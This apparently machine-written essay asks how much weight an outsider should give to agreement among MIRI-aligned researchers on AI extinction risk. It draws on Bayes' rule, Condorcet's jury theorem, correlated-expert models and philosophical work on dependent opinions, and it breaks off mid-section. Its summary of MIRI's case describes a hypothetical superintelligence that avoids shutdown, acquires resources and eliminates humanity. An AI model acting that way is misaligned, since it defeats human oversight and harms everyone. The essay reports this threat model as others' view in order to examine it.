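# Whether agreement among MIRI-aligned researchers is independent evidence about AI risk

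## What MIRI and its allies believe, and how far they agree

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers believe that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods, everyone will almost certainly die. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines a superintelligence as an AI that can substantially surpass humanity in everything that matters strategically, including science, economics and war.

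A number of researchers and writers outside the institute hold the same view. Many of them learned it from the same teachers and texts, and they know one another. If twenty of them agree, an outsider has to decide whether to count that as twenty separate judgements, one judgement repeated twenty times, or something in between. The outsider can work on this question without first deciding whether AI is dangerous. It helps to start with what these people believe and how many are on record as believing it, because their agreement is less well documented than people often assume.

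### MIRI and its allies

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's history, the founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that such a system would not share human values unless somebody worked out how to make it do so. Researchers now call this the alignment problem, and the institute turned most of its research to it. From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. Those posts led to the community blog LessWrong, where much of the argument about AI risk has since taken place.

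The institute took its present name in 2013 and spent the next five years mainly on mathematical problems that it thought underlay alignment. By 2020 its leaders doubted that this work, or anyone else's, would succeed in time. Since 2023 they have put much of their effort into warning the public and policymakers. In 2024 they added a technical governance programme, whose staff study questions such as how countries could verify one another's compliance with an AI agreement.

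In May 2026 MIRI's *Team* page listed 26 people, five of them in leadership. Ten of the other 21 worked in communications, writing, media or outreach. Eight had research titles, and four of them worked on governance. With Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, MIRI had about ten researchers, so anyone who speaks of twenty MIRI-aligned researchers must be counting some who work outside MIRI.

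Here, an ally is someone who accepts both MIRI's main arguments and its near-certain pessimism. Many sympathetic people are not that certain. The bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, for instance, both recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's latest book to general readers, but Asterisk's *More Was Possible* notes that they are much less certain of its main premise. Because this definition requires near-certainty, an outsider learns nothing from the fact that all allies are nearly certain. Agreement can be a finding only in a group whose members qualified some other way, such as by working at MIRI or having studied its arguments.

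### The strong claim and the weak claim

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with something like today's techniques and understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." In a passage quoted in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book Review*, they add that they do not mean this as hyperbole. This report uses "the strong claim" to mean that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly cause human extinction.

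MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay for general readers, summarises the argument. Progress in AI will not stop at the human level, since computers are faster than brains and much easier to expand. A system able to finish long, difficult projects has to pursue its objectives persistently and work around obstacles. Developers train a modern AI until it behaves well rather than writing its objectives into it, and good behaviour in training does not show what the system would pursue once it had real power. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, and therefore to get rid of people. Developers also cannot rehearse safely, because the first test of a system strong enough to defeat humanity would take place when it could already do so.

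According to the essay, MIRI's research leadership also puts the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. This differs slightly from the book's thesis, which is about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence with current methods. The 90% figure also has to account for the chance that nobody builds one, or that someone finds better methods first. Someone nearly certain of the book's thesis could still give a much lower probability of extinction if they expected development to halt.

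Far more people accept the weak claim, that advanced AI carries a serious risk (a few per cent or more) of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. When the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability of such an outcome, half of those who answered gave 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and one of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited, declined because he thought many of the questions assumed the pessimists' point of view.

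Outsiders should distinguish the two claims, which are easy to confuse. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% supports the weak claim and, unless she thinks superintelligence is unlikely or a long way off, rejects the strong one. The claims also lead to different policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international authority to monitor every cluster larger than eight of the best chips of 2024, and a ban on publishing research on more efficient AI techniques. Transformer's *Book Review* calls these demands draconian. Somebody who accepts only the weak claim might want more safety research and stricter testing instead. The question is therefore how much agreement on the strong claim is worth, and wide support for the weak claim can't substitute for that agreement.

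### What the 2021 survey can establish

*The Problem* states a view on behalf of MIRI's research scientists, but it does not say how many people at MIRI hold the strong claim. The best count available is old. It comes from *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), a survey that Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, ran in May 2021. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, research centres in Oxford and Berkeley, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, including some who had recently left OpenAI. He asked how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically worse than it might have, first because humanity did too little technical research on AI safety, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

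Forty-four people replied. The mean answers were about 0.3 to the first question and 0.4 to the second, and the medians were 0.2 and 0.3. Bensinger cautioned that people's views may have affected whether they replied, and that some respondents may have known he thought the risk was high.

Seventeen of the 117 recipients worked at MIRI. Of the 27 respondents who named an affiliation, five named MIRI. In the discussion under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger broke down the answers to the second question:

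| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| OpenAI | about 0.21 | 0.26 |
| All with a named affiliation other than MIRI | 0.278 | 0.26 |
| No affiliation given | about 0.45 | 0.35 |

If the two MIRI figures are exact, they nearly determine the five answers. A mean of 0.8 makes the answers add up to 4.0, and a median of 0.7 makes the middle one 0.7. Since no answer can exceed 1, the lowest two must be between 0.6 and 0.7 and the highest two must be at least 0.9. So three of the five respondents gave a probability of roughly two in three, which is very pessimistic but not near-certain. Their answers don't show whether they held the strong claim, because the question also covered bad futures other than extinction and wasn't conditional on anyone building a superintelligence.

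The five replies from MIRI are enough to show that it was more worried than the other named organisations, since even its least worried respondent gave more than twice their median, but they are too few to show that people at MIRI agreed with each other. Suppose that only 11 of the 17 recipients at MIRI would have answered 0.6 or more. Five people drawn at random from the 17 would still all come from those 11 about once in thirteen draws. The five also weren't drawn at random, since they chose to reply. Another 17 respondents gave no affiliation. Some of them may also have worked at MIRI, and nobody can say in which direction their answers would change MIRI's results.

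In a later comment, Bensinger looked at a different group of 27 people from the same survey, made up of respondents who had ticked a box to say that they did, or had done, a lot of technical safety research, wherever they worked. Only three of them gave an answer above 80% to at least one question, and at least two of those three were from MIRI. Nine of the 27 gave 66% or more.

The survey also let Bensinger check a prediction he had made in 2017, that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI and four other organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to his first question. In the survey, 11 of 19 (58%) did. He thought part of the gap reflected changes in the field since 2017, and he also took it as a reason to doubt his original prediction. This is a small piece of evidence, but it suggests that even insiders can overestimate how much researchers agree.

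Other surveys don't fill the gap. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett ran a similar survey at about the same time and got 75 replies, with a mean estimate of 23% and a median of 10% for the probability of existential catastrophe due to AI, but only one respondent named MIRI as an employer. In February 2026 the organisers of a gathering for people who work on existential risk polled those planning to attend. The 59 who let their answers be published gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but the organisers did not break the answers down by employer. Nobody seems to have published a newer survey that reports MIRI's staff separately.

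Views also seem to vary within MIRI. One commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* said that some others at MIRI were "much more optimistic than Nate" (Soares), which could describe someone who puts the risk at 80% or at 30%. Near-consensus looks well supported among MIRI's leaders, who have publicly endorsed the view. It is plausible among the rest of the research staff, but the evidence there is MIRI's own account and five old replies.

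### From even odds to near-certainty

MIRI's reputation for near-certainty is fairly recent. Before the 2021 survey, people who followed the field tended to think its staff put the risk at around 50%. Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher there, had given about that figure. When Bensinger invited readers to predict his results, one commenter on *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* guessed that people at MIRI would average about 50% and people elsewhere about 10%. The actual averages on the second question were higher, at 80% and 28%.

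By then MIRI's leaders had lost confidence in their own research. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post on "death with dignity" in which he called survival "unattainable". In March 2023 he was above 90% in a list of public estimates on the SSC Podcast, where the other figures were 50% or less. The list's compiler admitted that this gave the false impression that everyone except Yudkowsky was at 50% or below, but wrote that he had trouble thinking of other well-known pessimists who had published a number. More recently a journalist recalled in DT Next's profile *DoomsdAI* that at their first meeting Yudkowsky had put the chance of AI killing him at 99.5%.

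Some of this rise may come from a change in who was speaking. The early figures are Shlegeris's own and outsiders' impressions of the staff as a whole, while the later ones are mostly Yudkowsky's or the leadership's. The questions also differ, and there is no series of the same people answering the same question each year. Still, there is little doubt about the direction, since the leaders themselves say they turned pessimistic around 2020 because alignment research was moving too slowly. Colleagues might have lost hope together because they saw the same disappointing results, or because the most respected person among them lost hope, and the published numbers are consistent with both explanations.

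### What it means to update on an opinion

A person's credence in a claim is the degree of belief she gives it, expressed as a probability. Bayes' rule describes how a credence should change when evidence arrives, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9: one part for the claim, nine against. The rule is then

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

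where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

An opinion is evidence for a claim if the person would be more likely to hold it were the claim true than were it false. Suppose an outsider gives the strong claim a credence of 10%, then learns that a researcher who has studied the matter endorses it. She considers only the fact that he was convinced, not his arguments. If she thinks he would endorse the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, the likelihood ratio is 3, her odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, and her credence rises to 25%. If instead she thinks he would endorse it with probability 0.9 either way, perhaps because everyone he trusts believes it, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 10%, even if he is sincere, clever and well informed.

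Most of the dispute about MIRI concerns the second of those probabilities, how often people like these would end up convinced if the strong claim were false. To go from 10% to 90%, the outsider needs a likelihood ratio of 81. For a single opinion to supply that, the researcher's chance of endorsing the claim if it were false could be no more than about 1.2%, which is a very low error rate for anyone forecasting a technology that doesn't exist yet. Four researchers with a ratio of 3 each would also be enough, since 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 is 81. But she can multiply the ratios like this only if the four opinions are conditionally independent, meaning that once she knows whether the claim is true, learning one opinion doesn't help her predict the others.

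## Why independent agreement is strong evidence and correlated agreement is weak

The outsider reached 81 by multiplying likelihood ratios, which is the Bayesian version of a much older result. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that, under two assumptions, a group's majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and that the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. Both assumptions of this result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, are in doubt for MIRI-aligned researchers.

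### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Condorcet assumed that the voters are competent, meaning that each has the same probability p, greater than one half, of being right. He also assumed that they are independent, meaning that learning one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is.

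If three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. This rises to 68.3% with five voters, about 75% with eleven, and about 98% with 101. Each voter is no better informed than before, but in a larger group it is less likely that more than half are wrong.

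These figures describe a majority's accuracy before anyone has voted. An outsider looking at MIRI already knows how its leaders voted and wants to know what their unanimity is worth. Suppose each person endorses a claim with probability p if it is true and rejects it with probability p if it is false. One endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of p/(1−p), and n endorsements have a ratio of

(p/(1−p))ⁿ

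At p = 0.6, each researcher is only slightly more reliable than a coin flip. One endorsement then gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but eleven independent endorsements give about 86, and twenty give about 3,300. An outsider who starts at 10% would reach 91% after eleven endorsements and 99.7% after twenty.

A dissenting opinion counts equally in the other direction, so on these assumptions only the margin matters. If twenty people split 11 to 9, the ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, the same as if only two people gave opinions and both agreed. If the opinions were independent, near-unanimity among the twenty would therefore be much stronger evidence than a bare majority.

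### Conditional independence

The independence that the outsider needs is conditional. Write A for one researcher's endorsement and B for another's. The two are conditionally independent if

P(A and B | claim true) = P(A | claim true) × P(B | claim true)

and the same equation holds when the claim is false. It would be a mistake to ask for opinions that are unrelated altogether, because competent people's opinions go together simply through tracking the same fact. Two doctors who test a patient for a virus will mostly agree, since the patient either has it or doesn't. The trouble starts if something in the patient's physiology can spoil both tests. One doctor's false result then makes the other's more likely, and a second positive test is worth less than the first.

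People's errors can be correlated even if they have never met. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann describe the tempting mistake of thinking that votes are statistically independent as long as the voters don't influence each other. Even if a secret ballot stops jurors from copying one another's votes, they may all have heard the same lying witness, learned the same way of thinking, or sat in a courtroom too hot for anyone to concentrate. If one juror gets the verdict wrong, it becomes more likely that some such common cause was at work, and so more likely that the others got it wrong too.

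A MIRI-aligned researcher could truthfully say that he copied nobody and thought the matter through himself, and his opinion could still fail the test for independence. Followers who adopt a leader's view fail it, but so do jurors who all hear the same evidence. In the extreme case, where all twenty people would endorse the claim whenever the first one did, the outsider should use a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 3,300.

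### The effective number of opinions

Real groups fall between these extremes. The arithmetic is simplest for numerical estimates. Suppose n forecasters each estimate some quantity, such as the year a technology will arrive, and each forecaster's errors average zero over many such questions. Let σ² be the variance of each forecaster's error (the average of its square), and let r ≥ 0 be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors.

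It helps to split each error into a part that everyone shares, with variance rσ², and a part peculiar to that forecaster, with variance (1−r)σ². If the outsider averages all n estimates, the individual parts tend to cancel and their variance falls to (1−r)σ²/n. The shared part doesn't cancel at all, because it is the same in every estimate. The variance of the average is therefore

rσ² + (1−r)σ²/n = σ² × (1 + (n−1)r)/n

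The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of opinions:

m = n/(1 + (n−1)r)

For twenty people, the effective number is 20/6.7, or about 3, at a correlation of 0.3, and 20/10.5, or about 1.9, at a correlation of 0.5. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Correlation between errors (r) | 5 people | 20 people | 100 people | Ceiling (1/r) |
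|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If each forecaster is typically off by ten years, the average of twenty independent forecasts is typically off by 2.2 years. If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is typically off by 5.8 years, and adding more such forecasters cannot bring that below 5.5.

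The formula goes back to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They focused on errors that follow a multivariate normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several quantities at once), which they thought was a reasonable approximation in many practical cases. The result surprised other researchers. Morrison and Schmittlein tried to explain the intuition behind it in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), where they wrote that an extra, correlated expert usually adds very little.

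If the correlation between members' errors is 0.5, adding a twenty-first member to a group raises the effective number of independent opinions from 1.905 to 1.909. An equally accurate forecaster whose errors are independent of the group's would add one whole opinion. Even an independent forecaster whose errors are typically twice as large would add a quarter of an opinion if the outsider weighted the estimates properly, more than fifty times what the twenty-first member adds. An outsider who has already heard from several MIRI-aligned researchers should therefore usually consult a somewhat less expert person with a different background rather than another member of the same circle.

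### How correlated experts usually are

Experts' judgements in other fields often have correlations well above 0.5. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models how such correlations arise and collects earlier measurements of them, which ranged from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and from 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. It also describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated how many advertising pages the magazine had sold in a year, each using the same five pieces of information. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60. If their errors were correlated to the same degree, the thirteen estimates together provided about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones.

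The formula needs the correlation between errors. Judgements can also be correlated because everyone is tracking the same truth, which is not a problem. The high figures for other fields make a high correlation among AI researchers plausible, but we can't infer a value of r for MIRI from them.

The model does explain why high correlations are so common. Broomell and Budescu treat each expert's opinion as a weighted average of the available pieces of evidence plus random noise. Suppose there are two unrelated pieces of evidence. One expert gives the first piece two thirds of the weight and the second one third, while the other expert does the reverse. If there is no noise, their opinions have a correlation of 0.8. If the two pieces of evidence are themselves correlated at 0.5, the correlation between the opinions rises to 0.93. Two people can therefore argue constantly about which consideration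 matters most and still give an outsider nearly duplicate opinions. MIRI researchers disagree with one another about many things, but those disagreements alone don't show that their conclusions are independent.

### Yes-or-no opinions

The effective-number formula is exact for the average of equally accurate numerical estimates. (If correlation varies between pairs of people, r is the average over all pairs.) For yes-or-no opinions, such as whether someone endorses the strong claim, it is only a guide, because each person's accuracy and the correlation between people are not enough to determine how strong the evidence is. Kaniovski (2008) proved two theorems about juries of equally competent members. Positive correlation makes the jury less accurate under one theorem, but makes no difference under the other, which covers a particular family of voting patterns.

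The gap can be large when opinions are unanimous. Imagine twenty people who are each right 60% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two of them. Here are two ways in which that could come about:

- On 30% of questions they all share a single opinion, and on the other 70% they judge independently. If all twenty agree, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, exactly what one person would supply.
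- Questions vary in difficulty, so everybody's chance of being right rises and falls together around an average of 60%. If that chance follows a beta distribution (a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1), the ratio for twenty who agree is about 4.8.

The formula's three effective opinions would give a ratio of about 3.4, which lies between the two results. The first result is so low because twenty independent people with 60% accuracy would all be right on only about one question in 27,000. When all twenty agree, the question is almost certainly one where they share an opinion. Perfect agreement among many people on a hard question is therefore some evidence that something links them.

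Correlation is sometimes harmless. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha 1991) extends Condorcet's result to dependent voters, showing that a large enough majority still approaches certainty if the average correlation is sufficiently small. Even a sizeable correlation need not limit how reliable a majority can be on yes-or-no questions. Suppose everyone's chance of being right varies with the question but never falls below 55%. Their votes will be positively correlated, because people do better together on easy questions and worse together on hard ones, but a big enough majority will still be right nearly every time. Reliability is limited when most people go wrong together on some questions. Whether the strong claim is one of those questions depends on how competent people are to judge it.

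### The competence assumption

Condorcet's theorem also implies that if each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three voters, 31.7% with five, and about 25% with eleven. If twenty such people all endorsed a claim, the likelihood ratio would be about 1 to 3,300, and the outsider ought to become almost certain that the claim was false. So before she counts their agreement as evidence for a claim, she has to know whether each of them is right more or less than half the time.

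Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody has a record of being right or wrong about what happens afterwards. This means a researcher's accuracy on the question can't be measured the way a weather forecaster's can, by comparing each day's forecast with the next day's weather. If the strong claim is true, nobody will survive to check the predictions.

Agreement can't substitute for the missing track record. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined data from panels of experts who had estimated quantities whose true values were known. He concluded that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Those panels were an easier test than AI risk because their answers could be checked.

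A track record on other questions would help somewhat, but its value depends on how similar those questions are to this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a person can judge guilt or innocence correctly in most cases and still usually be wrong when a witness seems honest but is lying. Similarly, a researcher might judge questions about AI well in general but judge this one badly, if the arguments about superintelligence are persuasive but mistaken.

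Condorcet's theorem assumes that people's opinions are independent and that people are more often right than wrong, but these assumptions are hard to justify together. To make the opinions independent, we have to hold fixed everything that influences them all, including the arguments people share. We can then no longer assume that people are more often right than wrong, because those arguments might be misleading. Dietrich (2008) concluded that no single way of understanding the probabilities justifies both assumptions at once. He and Spiekermann later proved a version in which people only need to be competent more often than not. In that version, majorities are still more accurate in larger groups, but their accuracy levels off below 100% unless the shared circumstances never mislead.

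For someone weighing endorsements, a researcher is competent if her endorsement has a likelihood ratio above 1, even if she falls below the threshold of one half. The strong claim is so demanding that many sensible people might hesitate to endorse it even if it were true. Suppose a researcher would endorse it with probability 0.3 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false. If the claim were true, she would be more likely than not to miss it, and a majority of people like her would probably reject it. Yet her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 6, twice that of the researcher in the earlier example.

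People also vary in competence, which a headcount doesn't show. If two people who guess at random join three who are each right 60% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 64.8% to 61.2%. In the Bayesian calculation, a guesser has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't affect the result, as long as the outsider knows who is guessing. If she counted everyone on MIRI's staff as a separate expert on alignment, including the people it hired to write and do outreach, she would credit some of them with competence she had no reason to assume.

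An outsider can put a probability on the group's competence. Suppose she is 80% confident that these researchers' way of thinking suits the question, so that each is right 70% of the time, and gives a 20% chance that it systematically misleads them, so that each is wrong 70% of the time. Suppose also that their opinions are independent given either possibility. One endorsement then gives her a likelihood ratio of 1.6, three give 3.1 and five give 3.8. No number of endorsements can take the ratio past 4, which is 80% divided by 20%. If she started out 10% confident in the researchers' claim, their endorsements alone could never raise her confidence above about 31%. After the first five or so, further endorsements would add almost nothing, while a good reason to raise her 80% to 95% would lift the limit from 4 to 19.

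## Whether a follower's agreement adds anything

The effective-number formula treats all members of a group alike, but an outsider usually hears from them one at a time. Suppose she already knows that Yudkowsky holds the strong claim, and then meets a second researcher who learned it from him and also holds it. Whether she should become more confident depends on what kind of follower the second researcher is, and philosophers have disagreed since 2001 about which kinds of follower add evidence by agreeing.

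### The guru and his followers

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other when she can't judge the subject herself. She might count how many other experts take each side. To show how this could mislead her, Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, only because he believes it. If she hears a view from the guru and then from a thousand of these followers, their agreement gives her no further reason to believe it. Likewise, a rumour doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it, if all four passed it on uncritically.

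The followers share all the guru's beliefs on the subject, so they are exactly as reliable as he is. This is a problem for methods of combining opinions that give weight to anybody who does better than chance. Goldman's example was a 1981 model by Lehrer and Wagner, in which each additional clone of the guru would move the layperson further towards the guru's view.

Goldman's proof uses likelihood ratios. Let X stand for the guru's belief in a claim and Y for a follower's belief in it. Together they have a likelihood ratio of

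P(X and Y | claim true) / P(X and Y | claim false)

which, by the rules of probability, equals

[P(X | claim true) / P(X | claim false)] × [P(Y | X, claim true) / P(Y | X, claim false)]

The left-hand bracket is how strongly the guru's belief alone supports the claim, and the right-hand bracket is how much the follower's agreement adds. A slavish follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the claim is true or false, so the right-hand bracket is 1 and his agreement adds nothing.

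A follower's agreement can add no evidence even if the follower sometimes disagrees. Goldman called Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X if Y is just as likely to agree with X when the claim is false as when it is true. Whether that likelihood is 100%, 80% or 40% makes no difference, because it cancels. Suppose Yudkowsky's endorsement takes the outsider from 10% to 25%, as in the earlier example. If a colleague would agree with him 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true, the outsider should stay at 25%. If the colleague would agree 90% of the time were the claim true and 60% were it false, the right-hand bracket is 1.5 and the outsider should go to 33%. Agreement from a fully independent colleague with a ratio of 3 would take her to 50%.

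Goldman described two ways a second person's agreement with a guru could add evidence. She might reach the belief by a path that bypasses the guru, as when two people witness an event separately or run separate experiments. Or she might listen to the guru's reasons, think of objections he had not considered, and agree only after finding answers to them. Either way, she could have rejected the claim if the guru had accepted it by mistake. A researcher who learned the strong claim from MIRI did not bypass MIRI, so his agreement adds evidence only if he tested MIRI's reasons in the second way.

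Goldman thought independence was a poor default assumption about experts, because two people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, even if neither has influenced the other. The philosopher John Pollock had suggested to him something like the opposite, that an outsider could presume experts are independent until she learns otherwise. Goldman also thought that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a layperson who knew how each group formed its beliefs would have no reason to side with the creationists, because he assumed that creationists depended more on their opinion leaders.

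### Followers who are good judges of experts

Coady (2006) replied in *When Experts Disagree* that Goldman's principle fails in general and its proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate, Alves and Posselt say the assumption is that the probabilities stay constant. These probabilities are the layperson's own degrees of belief, and learning that somebody follows the guru can change them. Suppose she hears a forecast of cold weather, then learns that several sensible people believe it purely because they know the forecaster's record and trust him. They may be poor forecasters but good judges of forecasters. If so, their trust is a reason for her to trust him too.

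Coady's example is convincing, but it doesn't refute Goldman's algebra. If the layperson thinks a follower is equally likely to agree whether the claim is true or false, then by Bayes' rule the follower's agreement shouldn't change her confidence in the claim. The example shows that a follower can know nothing about the weather and still not be a non-discriminating reflector from the layperson's point of view, because she is unsure how good the forecaster is.

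Suppose that, before any forecast, she thinks frost and no frost equally likely. She also thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). He predicts frost, which raises her probability of frost to 70%. Her neighbour believes good forecasters 80% of the time and useless ones 20% of the time, whatever they predict. When she learns that the neighbour believes this forecast, she should raise her probability to 82%, because the forecaster is now more likely to be good. Had she already known that he was good, his forecast alone would have raised it to 90%, and the neighbour's agreement would have added nothing. More neighbours of this kind would bring her closer to 90% but never past it.

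Someone who accepts the strong claim because he has found Yudkowsky to be a careful thinker is like the neighbour, in that his agreement is evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement. However many such people there are, their agreement can make the outsider at most as confident in the claim as she would be if she knew Yudkowsky was a good judge of the question. They also have less to go on than the neighbour, who could compare past forecasts with the weather.

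### Followers who think before they follow

Most philosophers who write about disagreement agree with Goldman on the general point. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) quotes Adam Elga calling it "completely uncontroversial" that an additional opinion should change someone's view only to the extent that she thinks it is independent of the opinions she has already considered. In 2013 Jennifer Lackey rejected this claim, at least for people who are equally well informed and able.

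Barnett illustrates the argument with a logic exam taken by Anna, Beth and Chad, who are equally good at logic. Anna gives one answer to a question, while Beth and Chad give the opposite answer, which Chad copied from Beth. It seems that an outsider should treat this as one against one. Lackey replies that it depends on how Chad copied. If he did so responsibly, he either checked Beth's working or satisfied himself that she was a good source. A checked answer is more likely to be right than an unchecked one, and Chad's trust in Beth is some evidence that she deserves it, so in both cases his agreement adds something. If he would have copied her however bad she was at logic, he was being irrational and was never her equal. On Lackey's view, his opinion is then worthless because it is irrational, and no principle about dependence is needed to explain why.

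She also argued that people who rely only partly on a common source shouldn't be counted as a single source. Alves and Posselt give the example of two experts who separately read the same new book in their field and accept its conclusion. A layperson has more reason to believe the conclusion after hearing from both experts than from only one, because each brought their own expertise to the reading.

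Barnett accepted much of this, but he thought it left cases that only dependence could explain. Chad may be irrational to copy blindly, but he is exactly as accurate as Beth, so anyone who judges people by accuracy still needs a reason to ignore him. Barnett also gives a case in which nobody is irrational or copies anyone else.

### Agreement that could have been predicted

In this case, people judge the sex of chickens. Dawn goes by how a chicken moves its head, and millions of other people go by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, nobody ever misapplies them, and everyone has equally good evidence that their own method works. A chicken walks past, and Dawn judges it female while the millions judge it male. Barnett concludes that an outsider should think male and female equally likely. The millions have applied one method to one chicken, so they are all right or all wrong.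 Without Dawn, a million people using the strut method would give the outsider 90% confidence in their judgment, the same as one person would.

The millions may never have met, and each may have discovered the method alone. Barnett concluded that what matters is whether the outsider could have predicted the agreement. On his account, Chad's opinion is completely dependent on Beth's if the outsider could have been certain of it from knowing Beth's, setting aside anything the outsider has learned about what Chad actually concluded. Whether an opinion is dependent therefore varies with what the outsider knows about how people reached their views.

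This account clearly distinguishes between Lackey's cases. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer and then checks it. If the outsider knows that he never changes an answer after checking, she can predict that he will agree, so his agreement adds nothing. If he has a 50% chance of finding and correcting any mistake, she can't be sure he will agree, so his agreement is some evidence that Beth's answer has no mistake.

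Suppose that Chad doesn't check the answer but does check Beth's reliability before copying. If the outsider doesn't know what he decided, she learns from his copying that he judged Beth reliable, which is useful. If the outsider already knew that he trusted Beth, his answer gives her no further reason to believe Beth's. Likewise, an outsider who already knows that a colleague of Yudkowsky's greatly respects his judgement should count that respect once, and not again when the colleague simply adopts Yudkowsky's view of extinction.

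A follower's answers can also be unpredictable without his agreement adding any evidence. In one of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die before each question, writes the opposite of Beth's answer if he rolls a six, and copies her otherwise. The outsider can't predict Chad's answer with certainty, and if Beth is reliable, Chad will be right more often than not. But once the outsider has seen Beth's answer, she can learn only about the die from Chad's. Goldman's formula gives the same result, because Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong. So even if a MIRI researcher often disagrees with Yudkowsky, his agreement is informative only if he is more likely to disagree when Yudkowsky is wrong.

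A follower can also be accurate without adding evidence. Barnett imagines that Dawn asks three friends who work independently and adopts whichever answer is more popular. If each friend is right five times in six, Dawn is right about 93% of the time, by the reasoning of the jury theorem. She is more accurate than any of her friends, but anyone who has already heard from all three learns nothing from her. Similarly, a researcher who carefully averaged his colleagues' probabilities might be the best forecaster among them and still not be an additional independent source.

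### Partial dependence

To measure partial dependence, Barnett supposes that Beth and Chad are each right five times in six, so Beth's answer alone gives the outsider 83% confidence. If their answers are independent, both are right with probability 25/36 and both are wrong with probability 1/36. These are the only ways they can agree, so when they do, the outsider's confidence rises to 25/26, or 96%. If their answers are partly dependent, her confidence is usually between 83% and 96%.

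| How Chad's answer is related to Beth's | Confidence when both agree |
|---|---|
| He always copies her | 83% |
| He copies her on half the questions, chosen at random | 89% |
| He always copies her, then catches half her mistakes | 91% |
| Their answers are independent | 96% |
| Their strengths lie in different areas | 96% to 100% |

Barnett gives the figures for constant copying, independence and different strengths, and the other two follow from simple versions of his cases. The range for people with different strengths goes above the figure for independence because two such people rarely make the same mistake. If they never do, their agreement guarantees that they are right.

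The differences matter most when a group is split. Suppose Beth and Chad, who copy on half the questions, disagree with two equally accurate people who work independently. The count is two against two, but the likelihood ratio is 25 for the independent pair and about 7.9 for Beth and Chad, so the odds favour the independent pair by roughly 3 to 1. A critic of MIRI who reached his view alone could likewise outweigh an equally competent researcher who agrees with a view his colleagues already hold.

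### Whether experts should make up their own minds

In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (2020), Dellsén asks how far experts should let one another's opinions influence their own. He calls an expert autonomous on a question to the extent that other experts' opinions about it don't directly influence hers. She can be persuaded by a colleague's evidence and arguments without losing autonomy, so long as she evaluates them herself rather than taking the colleague's word for it.

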